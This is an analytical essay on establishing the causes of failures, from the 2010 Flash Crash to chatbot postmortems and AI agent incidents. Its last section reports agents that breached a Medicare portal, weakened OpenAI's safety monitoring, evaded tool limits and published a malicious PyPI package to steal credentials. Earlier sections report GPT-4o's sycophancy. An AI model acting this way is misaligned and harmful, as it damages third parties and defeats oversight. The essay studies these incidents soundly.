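Readers of the joint report drew different conclusions from it about the cause. In his statement *Crash Cart* (2010), CFTC commissioner Chilton took it to show that there was "no one culprit". Daly, in *The Telltale Trade*, denied that the cause was systemic and blamed one badly timed trade by someone who did not know how many buyers there were.

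### Was the sale large enough?

The day after the report came out, CME Group (2010) disputed its emphasis on the sale. The 75,000 contracts were only 1.3 per cent of the 5.7 million traded that day, and less than 9 per cent of the volume while the program was running. In the steepest three and a half minutes of the fall, the seller accounted for less than 5 per cent of sales. It also sold more than half of its contracts while the price was rising.

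CME operates the exchange, so it had an interest in saying that its markets had "functioned properly" throughout, but its figures are consistent with the joint report's. The program's low share of volume in the steepest minutes of the fall may partly reflect the rule's delay. In the table above, the program sells only 3 per cent of the volume in the minute when trading surges, then three times as many contracts in the next.

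A share of total volume is also a poor measure of pressure on the price. Traders who buy a contract and sell it seconds later add two trades to the volume but leave just as many contracts for others to buy. A better measure is how far sales by investors reducing their holdings exceeded what other investors wanted to buy and keep. In a later version of their paper, Kirilenko and colleagues put that excess at 33,944 contracts while the price was falling. The program sold about 35,000 in the same period. Subtracting its sales would eliminate the excess, but a smaller fall in the price would also have attracted fewer bargain hunters.

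CME's point about the recovery is harder to answer. The company took about 20 minutes to sell everything, so it sold the last 40,000 contracts in six or seven minutes after the pause. That is roughly 6,000 a minute, compared with about 2,600 a minute while the price was falling. If only the program's sales had determined the price, the price should have kept falling, and faster.

The sale may still have been necessary for the crash, but it was not sufficient. CME credited the pause with giving buyers time to return. The timing supports that view, but this is a single observation, and the price might have started rising at that level anyway.

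Researchers disagree even about how the program sold. Nanex, a market data firm, argued that it never placed orders designed to trade at once with a waiting buyer. If so, it offered contracts and waited for buyers, which puts less pressure on the price. Kirilenko and colleagues contrast this with a study of the seller's trades by the economists Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen, who found that half of its sell orders were market orders, which accept the best price available.

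### Did high-frequency traders make it worse?

After the crash, many people blamed high-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell rapidly and seldom hold much for long. Kirilenko and colleagues tested this claim using records of every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May, which showed the buying and selling accounts. All four researchers had worked for the CFTC as contractors or employees.

"The Flash Crash" sorts more than 15,000 accounts by behaviour. It counts an account as an intermediary if, over the three days before the crash, the account traded regularly but kept its holdings very small compared with its trading. It classes the 16 most active of these accounts as high-frequency traders and the rest as market makers. On the day of the crash, the high-frequency traders took part in about 29 per cent of trading, but together they never held more than about 4,000 contracts. The market makers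 never held more than 1,500, so neither group could have absorbed a sale of 75,000.

Kirilenko and colleagues compared the change in each group's holdings in each second with price changes in that second and the 20 before it. This relationship changed for market makers during the fall in prices, but for high-frequency traders it was not detectably different from the previous three days.

The result for high-frequency traders is weaker evidence than it may sound. The fall lasted only 808 seconds, compared with nearly 73,000 seconds of trading on the previous days, so a real change could have gone undetected. An average over 13 minutes may also hide what happened in a few crucial seconds. Shortly before the pause, the high-frequency traders quickly sold about 2,000 contracts they had bought earlier, and the price dropped further as they sold.

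Unchanged behaviour was not necessarily harmless, because a trading rule that does little damage on a calm day can do a lot in a crisis. On ordinary days, high-frequency traders did 34 per cent of the selling that filled waiting buy orders, but 55 per cent of it in the last 100 contracts before a price fell. They often sold at the last good price before slower traders could. In the 2014 version of the paper, Kirilenko and colleagues argued that this slightly speeds up price changes in calm markets and makes a fall worse in a crisis. They concluded that high-frequency traders "did not cause the Flash Crash, but contributed to it".

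The version published in 2017 is more cautious. It describes how holdings and prices moved together "without making causal inferences", because each affects the other. That caution is justified, because when a trader sells as the price falls, the sale may be pushing the price down, the fall may be prompting the sale, or both. The data could show who traded and when, but separating these possibilities would require something that changed the traders' behaviour without also changing the price.

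### A break between markets

In *The Flash Crash*, Menkveld and Yueshen (2019) looked for the weakness in the links between markets. Investors can trade the S&P 500 through E-minis in Chicago, through SPY, a fund that holds the index's shares, or through the shares themselves. When one of these becomes cheaper than the others, traders called arbitrageurs buy it and sell a more expensive one, which connects a seller in Chicago with buyers elsewhere. If arbitrageurs stop, "a large seller only meets local buyers" (Menkveld, 2017).

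Nobody recorded the strength of arbitrage directly, so Menkveld and Yueshen measured how far prices for the same thing differed between trading venues. They found that these prices diverged just before the crash, and that the stocks whose prices diverged first also crashed first, according to INSEAD Knowledge, the business school's magazine.

Comparing stocks is valuable because it gives many observations from a single afternoon. But a stock with few buyers might both trade at different prices across venues and crash early, without one causing the other. A rapid fall can also create price differences between venues because some prices update later than others. Menkveld and Yueshen call their evidence "suggestive", which seems right.

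Their account also has to fit evidence that arbitrage was working for at least part of the fall. Kirilenko and colleagues found that most of the excess selling went to traders who probably bought E-minis and sold shares at the same time. The two findings are compatible if arbitrageurs carried the selling into the stock market at first and then withdrew. To explain the withdrawal, investigators would need to know when and why each firm switched off its program or reduced its orders.

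### The trader the first inquiry missed

In April 2015, British police arrested Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded E-minis from his home in west London. The US government accused him of spoofing, which is placing orders with the intent to cancel them, so as to mislead other traders about supply or demand. *More on "Flash Crash, or Flash in a Pan?"* (Peterson, 2015) recounts that prosecutors and the CFTC alleged he had made $40 million and played a part in the flash crash.

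Spoof orders are hard to find in records of trades because a successful spoofer cancels them before they become trades. Kirilenko and colleagues had no data on unexecuted orders, so they could not have seen this kind of manipulation. HuffPost's *Lessons From the "Flash Crash" Regulatory Fiasco* argued that it took five years to find Sarao partly because outside researchers could not see the field that identifies who generated each order. This explains the researchers' difficulty better than that of the regulators, who could demand such data. The CFTC later shut off academic access to the trading data, which prevented Kirilenko and colleagues from directly estimating how much high-frequency traders cost the market makers.

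In *The Flash Crash* (2016), Aldrich, Grundfest (a former SEC commissioner) and Laughlin examined the entire order book, including cancelled orders, to the millisecond. They judged it "highly unlikely" that Sarao's orders could have caused the crash or that he could have foreseen it, as quoted in FindKnowDo's *Academics Deconstruct the Flash Crash of 2010*. They blamed market conditions that afternoon together with a large sell order "implemented in a particularly dislocating manner", a conclusion that largely supports the joint report.

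Their conclusion is about whether Sarao could have caused the crash by himself, which is a stronger claim than that he contributed to it. Even if he could not have caused it alone, he might have made buyers slightly more reluctant. Whether he could have foreseen the result matters to his legal responsibility, but it did not affect prices. Spoofing is a crime whether or not a crash follows. Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in 2016, so no trial tested his part in the crash.

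### Why complete trade records would not settle it

The SEC proposed a "consolidated audit trail" after the 2010 crash and adopted a rule requiring it in 2012. The rule requires exchanges and brokers to record orders for US shares and options from start to finish, including changes and cancellations, and to link them to customers. This would make spoofers in the stock market much easier to find. The audit trail does not cover futures, where the crash began.

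Even a perfect record of every order on 6 May would not show whether the flash crash would have happened without the 75,000-contract sale. Many other traders were responding to prices that the sale had helped to move. Without it, some would have bought more, some would have sold less and others would have left their programs running. Investigators can predict how Knight's router would have treated an order by reading one firm's code. To make such a prediction for the flash crash, they would need the programs and settings of thousands of accounts, as well as the decisions of the people who intervened by hand.

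Simulation is a partial substitute. A study published by the Institute for Financial Markets (2011) used nine computer simulations to reconstruct the crash. Researchers can remove the large seller from a simulation and see how the other traders react, but those traders follow rules the researchers chose. If the rules make buyers withdraw too readily, the large sale will look more destructive than it was. Matching the day's actual prices is only a limited check, because different sets of rules may produce much the same fall.

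The crash also happened only once, so investigators cannot compare failures before and after a change, as they can with cars that pass stopped school buses. Flash crashes in other markets and years involved different traders, products and safeguards. Economic theory offers a kind of general causation. Kirilenko and colleagues cite a model in which a large enough sale can crash a market without any bad news, because intermediaries can hold only so much. The data from 6 May fit that model, but they do not show that the price would have held without the sale.

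Several of the explanations could also be true together. The sale could have created the selling pressure, high-frequency traders could have sped up the fall, and a break in arbitrage could have cut the seller off from buyers elsewhere. The sale has the strongest support. It was about as large as the excess of selling during the fall, and analyses of two kinds of record point to it. The claim that Sarao's orders were necessary has the weakest support. It is still uncertain how much high-frequency trading and the break in arbitrage contributed, and more detailed timestamps would probably not settle this.

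### When somebody alters a statistical model

Statistical trading models create a further difficulty because their behaviour depends on numerical parameters as well as written rules. In January 2025 the SEC issued an order against Two Sigma, an investment firm that relies heavily on such models. The SEC found that a Two Sigma employee had changed parameters in more than a dozen models without authorisation, which led the firm to make trades for clients that it would not otherwise have made. Two Sigma staff had recognised by March 2019 that the models were vulnerable to such changes, but the firm did not address the problem until August 2023. It paid $90 million in penalties and repaid $165 million to the funds and accounts that had lost out.

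The causes of this case resemble those of Knight's failure more than those of the flash crash, because a single firm held the models and the harmful values came from a person's edits. A firm that has kept the old and new values can run its models with each and compare the trades. That would identify the altered parameters as the mechanism even if nobody could explain why the models made a particular forecast. If the harmful values had come from training on market data, there would have been no edit to find, and investigators would have had to work out which data produced them.

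## What have companies shown about why their chatbots misbehaved?

Like Two Sigma's unauthorised trades, some chatbot failures start with a person's edit, such as a badly worded instruction. Others come from training. Usually only the company that runs the chatbot can tell which, so the public depends heavily on its postmortem.

A chatbot's behaviour depends first on how its developer trained the underlying language model. The developer trains it on a huge quantity of text and then on examples of good answers. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes responses, reward signals score them, and training adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. One signal might score accuracy and another how much users like an answer. Once the model is in use, the company puts standing instructions, called a system prompt, before each conversation. Serving software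 sends each request to a server, supplies the earlier conversation and picks words from the model's output.

Engineers can quickly reverse a change to a system prompt or serving software to test whether it caused the misbehavior. To test a reward signal the same way, they would have to retrain the model without it.

In March 2016, Microsoft withdrew its Twitter chatbot, Tay, within a day of launch because Tay was posting racist messages. Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack by users who had exploited a vulnerability, but did not describe the vulnerability.

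### The flattering update to GPT-4o

OpenAI gave a much fuller account of a failure in 2025. Over 24 and 25 April, it released a new version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Users quickly complained of absurd flattery. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that when one user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. The New York Times investigation was based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

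OpenAI calls the behaviour sycophancy. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on 2 May 2025, it wrote that besides praising users, the model had validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours, and it reported that the answers were more balanced afterwards.

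This reversal is good evidence that something in the update made ChatGPT more flattering, because the same people were using the same product and the behaviour changed when the model did. However, OpenAI gave no measurements of flattery before and after the update, and it had not been testing new releases for sycophancy.

The Sunday change to the prompt is much weaker evidence about cause. OpenAI made the change to reduce the flattery quickly and did not claim that the old prompt had caused the flattery. An instruction can counteract a habit that came from training, just as the delivery robots would hit fewer gates if they were instructed to creep past every one, even with the same faulty detector.

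Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the version OpenAI restored in the rollback, released in late March, was also sycophantic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had written that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too flattering. OpenAI did not go back further because it did not want to lose the March version's gains in mathematics, science and coding. The rollback therefore shows that the April update made the flattery worse, but that some of it had an earlier cause.

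### Which part of the update was responsible?

OpenAI wrote in a short first post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, called that post "relatively thin". He welcomed the longer post of 2 May and compared it to a good postmortem of a service outage.

In the longer post, OpenAI says the update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's "early assessment" was that each "may have played a part in tipping the scales" when combined. For example, the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI believed the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy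 in check.

An example with invented scores shows how this could happen. An honest answer scores 8 on the primary signal and 5 on user ratings, while a flattering answer scores 6 and 9. If ratings have weight *w* and the primary signal has weight 1 − *w*, the honest answer's total is 8 − 3*w* and the flattering answer's is 6 + 3*w*. Training favours the honest answer when *w* is below one third. Above that, it favours the flattering answer, even though the primary signal still scores the honest one higher.

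OpenAI published neither the weights nor the scores, so nobody outside the company can check whether its signals crossed such a line. To find out what each change contributed, OpenAI could retrain the model with one change left out at a time. To learn how the changes to feedback, memory and data interacted, it would need to test all eight combinations of the three, and more if it included the other changes. If the flattery appeared only when the changes were combined, removing any one of them might have prevented it, so several would pass the but-for test.

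OpenAI wrote that it often tests small training adjustments separately before combining them into one model. If it kept those separate versions, it could have measured the sycophancy in each without any retraining. The May post reports no such comparison. OpenAI also wrote that it had seen cases in which the memory feature made sycophancy worse but had no evidence of a broad effect.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries are more definite. They write that OpenAI's teams "discovered the culprit", which was too much weight in training on exchanges that users liked. They describe no experiment that would justify more confidence than OpenAI itself expressed. This explanation, at least in its simplest form, also cannot account for the flattery already present in the March version if the ratings signal was new in April.

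### Why OpenAI released it anyway

OpenAI could be firmer about the organisational cause, because its own staff had made the decisions. Its automated tests of the new model "generally looked good". It had also run an A/B test, giving the new model to a small share of users and comparing their reactions with everyone else's, and those users seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI decided to go ahead, and later called this "the wrong call".

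The two accounts differ over how specific the warning was. OpenAI wrote that its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy in this version. OpenAI's account treats a missing test as the main failing, while the employees' account suggests that people had named the problem and that managers gave more weight to the metrics, including a higher chance that users would return each day.

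A formal test for sycophancy might have stopped the launch. Anthropic, a competitor, had developed one in 2022, and OpenAI's published rules for its models already discouraged the behaviour. A bad score would have given managers a number to weigh against the good scores, which a tester's unease could not. But this is a guess about what managers would have done, and rolling back a model cannot test it.

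### Grok and its instructions

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, blamed instructions when its chatbot Grok misbehaved on the social network X. After an update on 14 May 2025 Grok engaged in Holocaust denial. xAI attributed this to an "unauthorized modification" and promised checks so that nobody could change Grok's prompts without review. In the US Senate's *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), sent in July, members of Congress were still asking what those checks were. The phrase "unauthorized modification" is mainly about how the fault got past the company. It does not explain what the new wording did to the model.

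The letter followed a second failure. On 8 July Grok praised Hitler, posted antisemitic replies and at one point called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation, which is more specific than the one it gave in May. xAI said that at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July it updated code that feeds into Grok, and that the update brought back a set of old instructions. By its account, these remained active for 16 hours, until it disabled the chatbot.

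xAI wrote that it had found the harmful lines through "multiple ablations and experiments". In an ablation, engineers remove one part of a system and see what changes. The first of the lines it blamed described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to match the tone of the post it was answering, and a third to reply like a human and keep the exchange engaging. In a thread that already contained hate speech, xAI explained, these instructions led Grok to continue in the same vein.

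Such an ablation applies the but-for test, but xAI did not publish the results. Readers would need to know how many posts xAI replayed, and how often Grok gave a hateful reply with all the lines and with each one removed. xAI also removed the old code and "refactored the entire system", so the later improvement doesn't show which of xAI's changes mattered.

Outsiders could check some of this. Grok's replies were public posts, which established much of the sequence of events. Its official system prompt was also public, and Czopek (2025) reported in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* that xAI had changed it over the 4 July weekend. The new wording included an instruction to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". This is very close to the first line xAI blamed, but it was introduced several days earlier and by a different route.

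The timing favours xAI's explanation, since the worst posts came within a day of the code update and not over the weekend. The public instruction may still have contributed, because the old lines might have done less damage without it. Engineers could separate their effects by replaying the same posts with neither set of instructions, each alone, and both together. The statement Engadget quotes does not mention such a comparison.

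xAI said the harmful instructions reached Grok through other code, so the published prompt had not shown everything the model received. Readers of a published prompt have to trust the company that nothing else was added. The July failure also suggests that reviewing prompt changes is not enough if a software update can bring back old instructions, although xAI did not say whether its new checks had covered that code.

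Musk gave a different explanation on 9 July, writing that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". This partly agrees with xAI's account, which said the chatbot matched the tone of the people it was talking to. Musk's explanation is incomplete, because Engadget reported that some of the Nazi references appeared without any prompting.

None of these explanations identifies the original cause. An instruction to be blunt and engaging doesn't mention Hitler, and many people could follow it without praising him. Czopek wrote that Grok's training and the material it draws on likely played a role. Investigators could test this by giving other models the same instructions and posts. If those models stayed civil, something in how xAI trained Grok would be part of the cause.

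### When the fault was in the software around the model

Anthropic's postmortems show more convincingly how the failures happened, largely because the faults were in ordinary software. In August and early September 2025, users complained that its Claude models were giving worse answers. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reported that the company had traced this to three bugs. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*, one bug sent some requests to the wrong servers, another put odd characters or broken code into answers, and the third made the system select poorer responses more often than it should have. All three can make a chatbot worse without changing what it learned in training.

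The company's status page, which Willison (2025) quoted, gives dates for two of the bugs. One affected "a small percentage" of requests to the model Claude Sonnet 4 from 5 August to 4 September, and its impact grew from 29 August. Another affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and the smaller Haiku 3.5 from 26 August to 5 September. During the ten days when both bugs affected Sonnet 4, either could have caused a bad answer. If engineers had fixed only one in that period, complaints would have continued, and the engineers might have wrongly concluded that the bug they fixed was harmless.

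A bug that affects a small share of requests can produce many complaints and still barely change a test score. If a bug ruins 1 per cent of answers, someone who sends 50 requests a day has about a 40 per cent daily chance of getting at least one bad answer. But a model that normally scores 80 per cent on a test would still score about 79.2 per cent, a drop that looks like chance. InfoQ reported that the complaints at first looked like normal variation, and Anthropic admitted that it had taken too long to notice the problems.

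The 12 September entry in Anthropic's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), records that engineers had found the root causes, put a mitigation in place for each and saw no ongoing problems. Fixing each fault separately gives better evidence of cause than rolling back many changes at once. Outsiders still had to rely on Anthropic's figures for how many requests each bug had affected.

In spring 2026, users of Claude Code, a tool in which Claude writes and edits software, reported that it had become less capable. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes this to three changes.

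| Change | Introduced | Undone or fixed | Anthropic's main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March | 7 April | Slightly lower results in internal tests; user complaints |
| Earlier reasoning deleted repeatedly after an idle hour | 26 March | 10 April | Error in the code |
| Word limits on Claude's replies, added to the system prompt | 16 April | 20 April | Test results with and without lines of the prompt |

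The error that deleted earlier reasoning is the best explained of the three. Claude Code normally keeps a record of the model's reasoning so that the model can refer back to why it took earlier steps. To make it cheaper to resume an old session, Anthropic meant to clear most of that record once, after an hour without activity. A mistake in the code made the software clear it at every later turn as well. The model kept editing files with less and less record of why it had started, which would produce the forgetfulness and repetition that users described. Anyone who reads that code can predict the failure, as with Knight's missing counter.

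Anthropic also said, though more cautiously, that it believed this bug had used up customers' usage allowances faster than expected. Each deletion prevented the servers from reusing work stored from the previous request.

Customers who used the same models through Anthropic's programming interface, without Claude Code, were not affected. This suggests that the problem was in the software and settings around the models, much as the failure of only one of Knight's servers suggested that its missing code was the cause.

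The evidence on the word limits is statistical and weaker. Anthropic removed lines from the system prompt to measure the effect of each, using a broader set of tests than before the release. One test showed a 3 per cent drop for both models. On a test of 500 tasks that a model passes 70 per cent of the time, two independent runs can easily differ by 3 percentage points by chance. Chance is a less likely explanation when two models show the same drop, but a more likely one when the result is picked from many tests. Anthropic did not report the size of the test or how much its results normally vary.

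Anthropic deliberately lowered the reasoning effort from high to medium. Some users had found the high setting so slow that the program seemed frozen, and the company's tests showed only a slight loss of quality at medium. Anthropic later called the change "the wrong tradeoff". In this case, how the change made answers worse was never in doubt, since more reasoning generally produces better ones. The explanation lies in how the company weighed speed against quality.

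According to the dates in the table, none of the three changes should have affected anyone with up-to-date software between 10 and 16 April. Anthropic did not report whether complaints fell in those six days and rose again afterwards. If they did, the explanation would look complete. If complaints did not fall, there may have been a fourth cause, or many users may not have installed the fix.

Anthropic explained in detail why its checks had missed the deletion bug. The bug appeared only in sessions left idle, and it passed human and automated code reviews. Many of the company's staff were using a different version of the program, and an unrelated change to how the program displayed reasoning hid the bug even in most tests of the public version. The company took more than a week to find and confirm the bug.

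Users could save records of their sessions, which gave them some evidence of their own. Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 session files containing 234,760 actions by the tool and found that Claude had shifted from studying the code first towards editing it straight away. InfoQ (2026) wrote that the symptoms closely matched Anthropic's explanation, although the company had not confirmed every claim in her audit. Users can learn from such records what changed and roughly when, but they can't see the faulty code on the company's side.

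### Tracing a habit to a reward

OpenAI came closer to finding the origin of a much less serious failure. Starting with GPT-5.1, released in November 2025, its models increasingly used goblins, gremlins and other creatures as metaphors. *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traced the habit to a reward signal that OpenAI had designed for "Nerdy", one of several personalities that ChatGPT users could choose.

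The first clue was that Nerdy produced 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of its mentions of "goblin", which implies that Nerdy responses mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as the others. This alone does not show that training was the cause, because Nerdy's system prompt asked for playful language, which might have been enough to produce the mentions.

OpenAI then examined answers that the model had written during reinforcement learning. It compared how the reward signals scored answers to the same task with and without "goblin" or "gremlin". In 76.2 per cent of the datasets examined, the Nerdy signal tended to score answers with those words higher.

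Comparing answers to the same task controls for differences between tasks, but the answers could still differ in other ways. Those with goblins may have been more playful throughout, and the signal may have rewarded the playfulness. OpenAI could easily test this by replacing only the word "goblin" in each answer and scoring it again, but it reports no such test. The distinction matters less for explaining how the habit grew, because reinforcement learning makes the whole of a high-scoring answer more likely, including words that did not raise the score.

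Goblins also turned up when users hadn't chosen Nerdy. OpenAI tracked how often they appeared during training with and without the Nerdy prompt, found that both rates rose by nearly the same proportion, and concluded that the behavior had spread from one setting to the other. Engineers sometimes reuse a model's answers as examples for later training, which could have spread the behavior further. OpenAI found many goblins among the training examples for GPT-5.5.

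This evidence fits the explanation well but does not prove it, because some other reward or body of text that favoured goblins everywhere would also have made both frequencies rise together. A decisive experiment would train two otherwise identical models, one with the Nerdy signal and one without, but OpenAI's post does not report one. The company both removed the signal and filtered creature words out of its training data, so if a later model mentioned goblins less often, the drop could not be attributed to either change alone.

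Events after the discovery provided only a partial test of the cause. Goblin mentions fell in GPT-5.4 after OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, which confirms where most of them had been appearing. GPT-5.5 never offered Nerdy to users, yet it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI says this is because GPT-5.5's training began before anyone found the cause. That is consistent with a habit carried in the weights, but it also means that removing the personality did not test the effect of the reward used to train it.

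Bogdanovici notes in a personal blog that OpenAI's post gives no absolute rates, no margins of error and no estimate of how much of the effect came from the prompt, the reward or the reused examples. Without absolute rates, the 175 per cent rise in "goblin" after GPT-5.1 could mean a change from 1 to 2.75 mentions per 100,000 answers, or from 1 to 2.75 per 100. OpenAI also wrote that the habit might have started before GPT-5.1, in which case something else may have first caused it.

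Even so, OpenAI's goblin investigation goes further than its investigation of GPT-4o's flattery. For the goblins, OpenAI compared scores from individual reward signals and tracked the behaviour through training, whereas its earlier post on GPT-4o gave a plausible explanation involving several changes at once. The goblin behaviour was also easier to study, because a computer can count uses of the word "goblin" more easily than instances of flattery.

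A second habit shows why even strong evidence of a failure's cause may not predict how often the failure will occur. Some OpenAI models used their web browser as a calculator while acting as if they had searched for information. OpenAI's researchers had attributed this to a training bug that rewarded superficial use of the web. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, reports that the habit first appeared with GPT-5.1 and was later measured at 11.0 cases per 100,000 turns in GPT-5.2 and 35.2 in GPT-5.4. By then, OpenAI had added a test for it to its checks on GPT-5.4.

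Williams and colleagues do not explain the increase. The bug may have remained, later models may have learned the behavior from reused examples, or the software around the models may have changed. The last possibility deserves attention because their attempt to predict the rate produced a large underestimate. They took real conversations with the older model, cut them off after a user's message and had GPT-5.4 write the next reply. This method predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns, about a twentieth of the true rate.

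Most of that error seems to have come from differences between the replay and the live service. Replaying users' conversations with GPT-5.4 itself would have removed little of it. Williams and colleagues suspect that they generated the replies with different software from what served customers, and they have since changed this. A replay can therefore miss a habit present in the model's weights if the surrounding software differs.

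### Choosing what to publish

Relying on postmortems is risky because the company under suspicion decides which failures to explain and how. It may prefer to describe a bug, which sounds like an accident, and leave out a choice it made for commercial reasons. The dispute over what OpenAI's testers had warned about shows the risk, since readers learned of the Slack channel from employees who spoke to reporters. A company also risks less by explaining goblins than by giving a detailed account of flattery when families are suing it over users' deaths.

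Companies can reply that nobody else has the evidence. Outsiders can count goblins in ChatGPT's answers but cannot see the reward that favoured them. Williams and colleagues similarly say that the strongest evidence for predicting misbehaviour comes from private conversations with current products. Their predictions were wrong by an average factor of 1.75 with OpenAI's own data and 2.44 with WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. The predictions made with WildChat still correctly identified which of two models would misbehave more in about 64 per cent of comparisons.

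Postmortems are indispensable, but that does not justify leaving out the results readers need to judge them. xAI could have published how often Grok produced hateful replies with and without each line of its instructions, and OpenAI could have published flattery scores for the model it withdrew and the one it restored. These figures would have revealed little about how the companies train their models.

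Partial disclosure lets outsiders run some tests themselves. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* (2026) shows that in April 2026 users discussed an instruction about goblins in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, a day before the company explained it. OpenAI's post then gave readers a command that starts Codex without the instruction. Anyone with the tool could run the same task with and without it and compare the results. This comparison tests what the instruction does, but not where the goblin habit came from.

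As with Cruise, the most credible statements are those that hurt the company. OpenAI admitted that it overrode its testers' doubts, and Anthropic admitted that it knowingly traded quality for speed. Anthropic's assurance that it never intentionally degrades its models is harder to check, and whether the change of 4 March contradicts it depends on what "degrade" means.

Selection also affects the public record, because a company has a good story to tell when it has found and fixed a bug, but may publish nothing when it can't find a cause. OpenAI has since disclosed six more incidents, according to CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior*. Without a count of the failures that companies investigated but could not explain, nobody can estimate how often the cause of a chatbot's misbehaviour can be found.

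## Can the actions of an AI agent be traced to a cause?

An AI agent can run programs, send messages and fill in forms as well as answer questions, and it may take hundreds of steps before a person looks at any of them. Each step builds on the earlier ones, so the agent has often gone wrong before the step that does the harm. The software that runs an agent usually keeps a transcript, which helps investigators. It contains the agent's instructions, the reasoning the model wrote out, each action the agent took and what websites or programs returned.

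### What OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed

According to Fortune, OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents by 16 October 2026, most of them from May or June. In June one of its agents breached an Australian portal for data from Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Information Age reported that the Australian government did not learn of the breach until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

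An organisation in this position can search its server logs for the agent's requests, if it still has the logs three months later. The logs may show which records the agent opened, but not what task it was working on or what it had read just before. That evidence is in the transcript, which the AI company holds. The dates show when the government heard of the breach, but not when OpenAI noticed it. According to ABC News, OpenAI disclosed in October that agents had weakened its safety monitoring, and said that it had no satisfying explanation.

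*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which Anthropic published on 9 October, sorts the company's own cases into four categories: running commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitting sensitive forms on real websites, getting around a restriction on data that required a token or a fee, and using link-shortening services to evade the limits of a web-fetching tool.

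In one case, on 18 July, Anthropic had a model called Claude Haiku 4.5 invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the model filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. Anthropic told the police 81 days later, on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). The police, who had not known about the tip, then found it in the website's records and confirmed that the site had marked it as spam and never forwarded it. They could therefore check for themselves what had happened to the tip, but not why the model had submitted it.

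Anthropic attributes most of the behaviour in its report to "persistence", meaning that when Claude can't complete a task as given, it works around a restriction instead of stopping. This describes a pattern but doesn't explain it. It also seems to fit the false tip in the Philadelphia case poorly. Anthropic had asked for tasks on live web pages, and submitting a form is one such task, whether or not there is a restriction to work around. The design of the exercise may therefore be a better explanation for the tip.

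Anthropic did not name the other organisations and left out details, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. It notified each government agency involved, so the agencies can compare its account with their own records, but other readers cannot.

### Incidents during cybersecurity tests

The best evidence about cause comes from tests that went wrong, because the testers kept transcripts and could run the same task many times. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models. In ten of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. The institute contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it.

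Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions. It did so in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). That leaves one such run among the other 79. A difference that large is very unlikely to be due to chance, so something about Mythos 5 or its setup made the behaviour more likely. But Mythos 5 took no such action in its other 34 attempts at the same challenge, so its training and the task did not determine the outcome on their own.

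The testers had deliberately given the agents internet access and had not told them to stay off it. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that the testers were not yet sure when the agents understood that their actions were real.

In September 2026 Anthropic published a much longer study of four other incidents, all in tests that one outside partner had built. Each test was a "capture the flag" exercise, in which the agent must break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The instructions stated there was no internet access, but a setup error had left the connection open.

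In the most serious incident, Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library from which programmers install most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it. One of them leaked a password or key, which the model used to enter a security company's database. PyPI removed the package within an hour. Anthropic believes all 15 systems belonged to security companies that install new packages to check them.

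Anthropic disclosed three of the incidents on 30 July after searching about 141,000 transcripts. That search missed another incident from January, which Anthropic found in August. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

### Why an agent's explanation is only a lead

In July, Anthropic said the models appeared to have attacked real systems because they believed the systems were part of the simulation. It based this explanation on the models' written reasoning, in which they regularly referred to the real internet as simulated. In September, it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on Claude's own statements about them.

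A model's explanation of its action is more output from the same model. It may reflect what led to the action, but it may also justify an action that something else produced, or leave out the real influence. People's explanations can be wrong too. Uber's operator in Tempe said she had been using the car's tablet, and investigators checked her statement against the tablet's records. An agent's stated reason has no such outside record, so investigators have to change the circumstances that reason refers to and see whether the behaviour changes.

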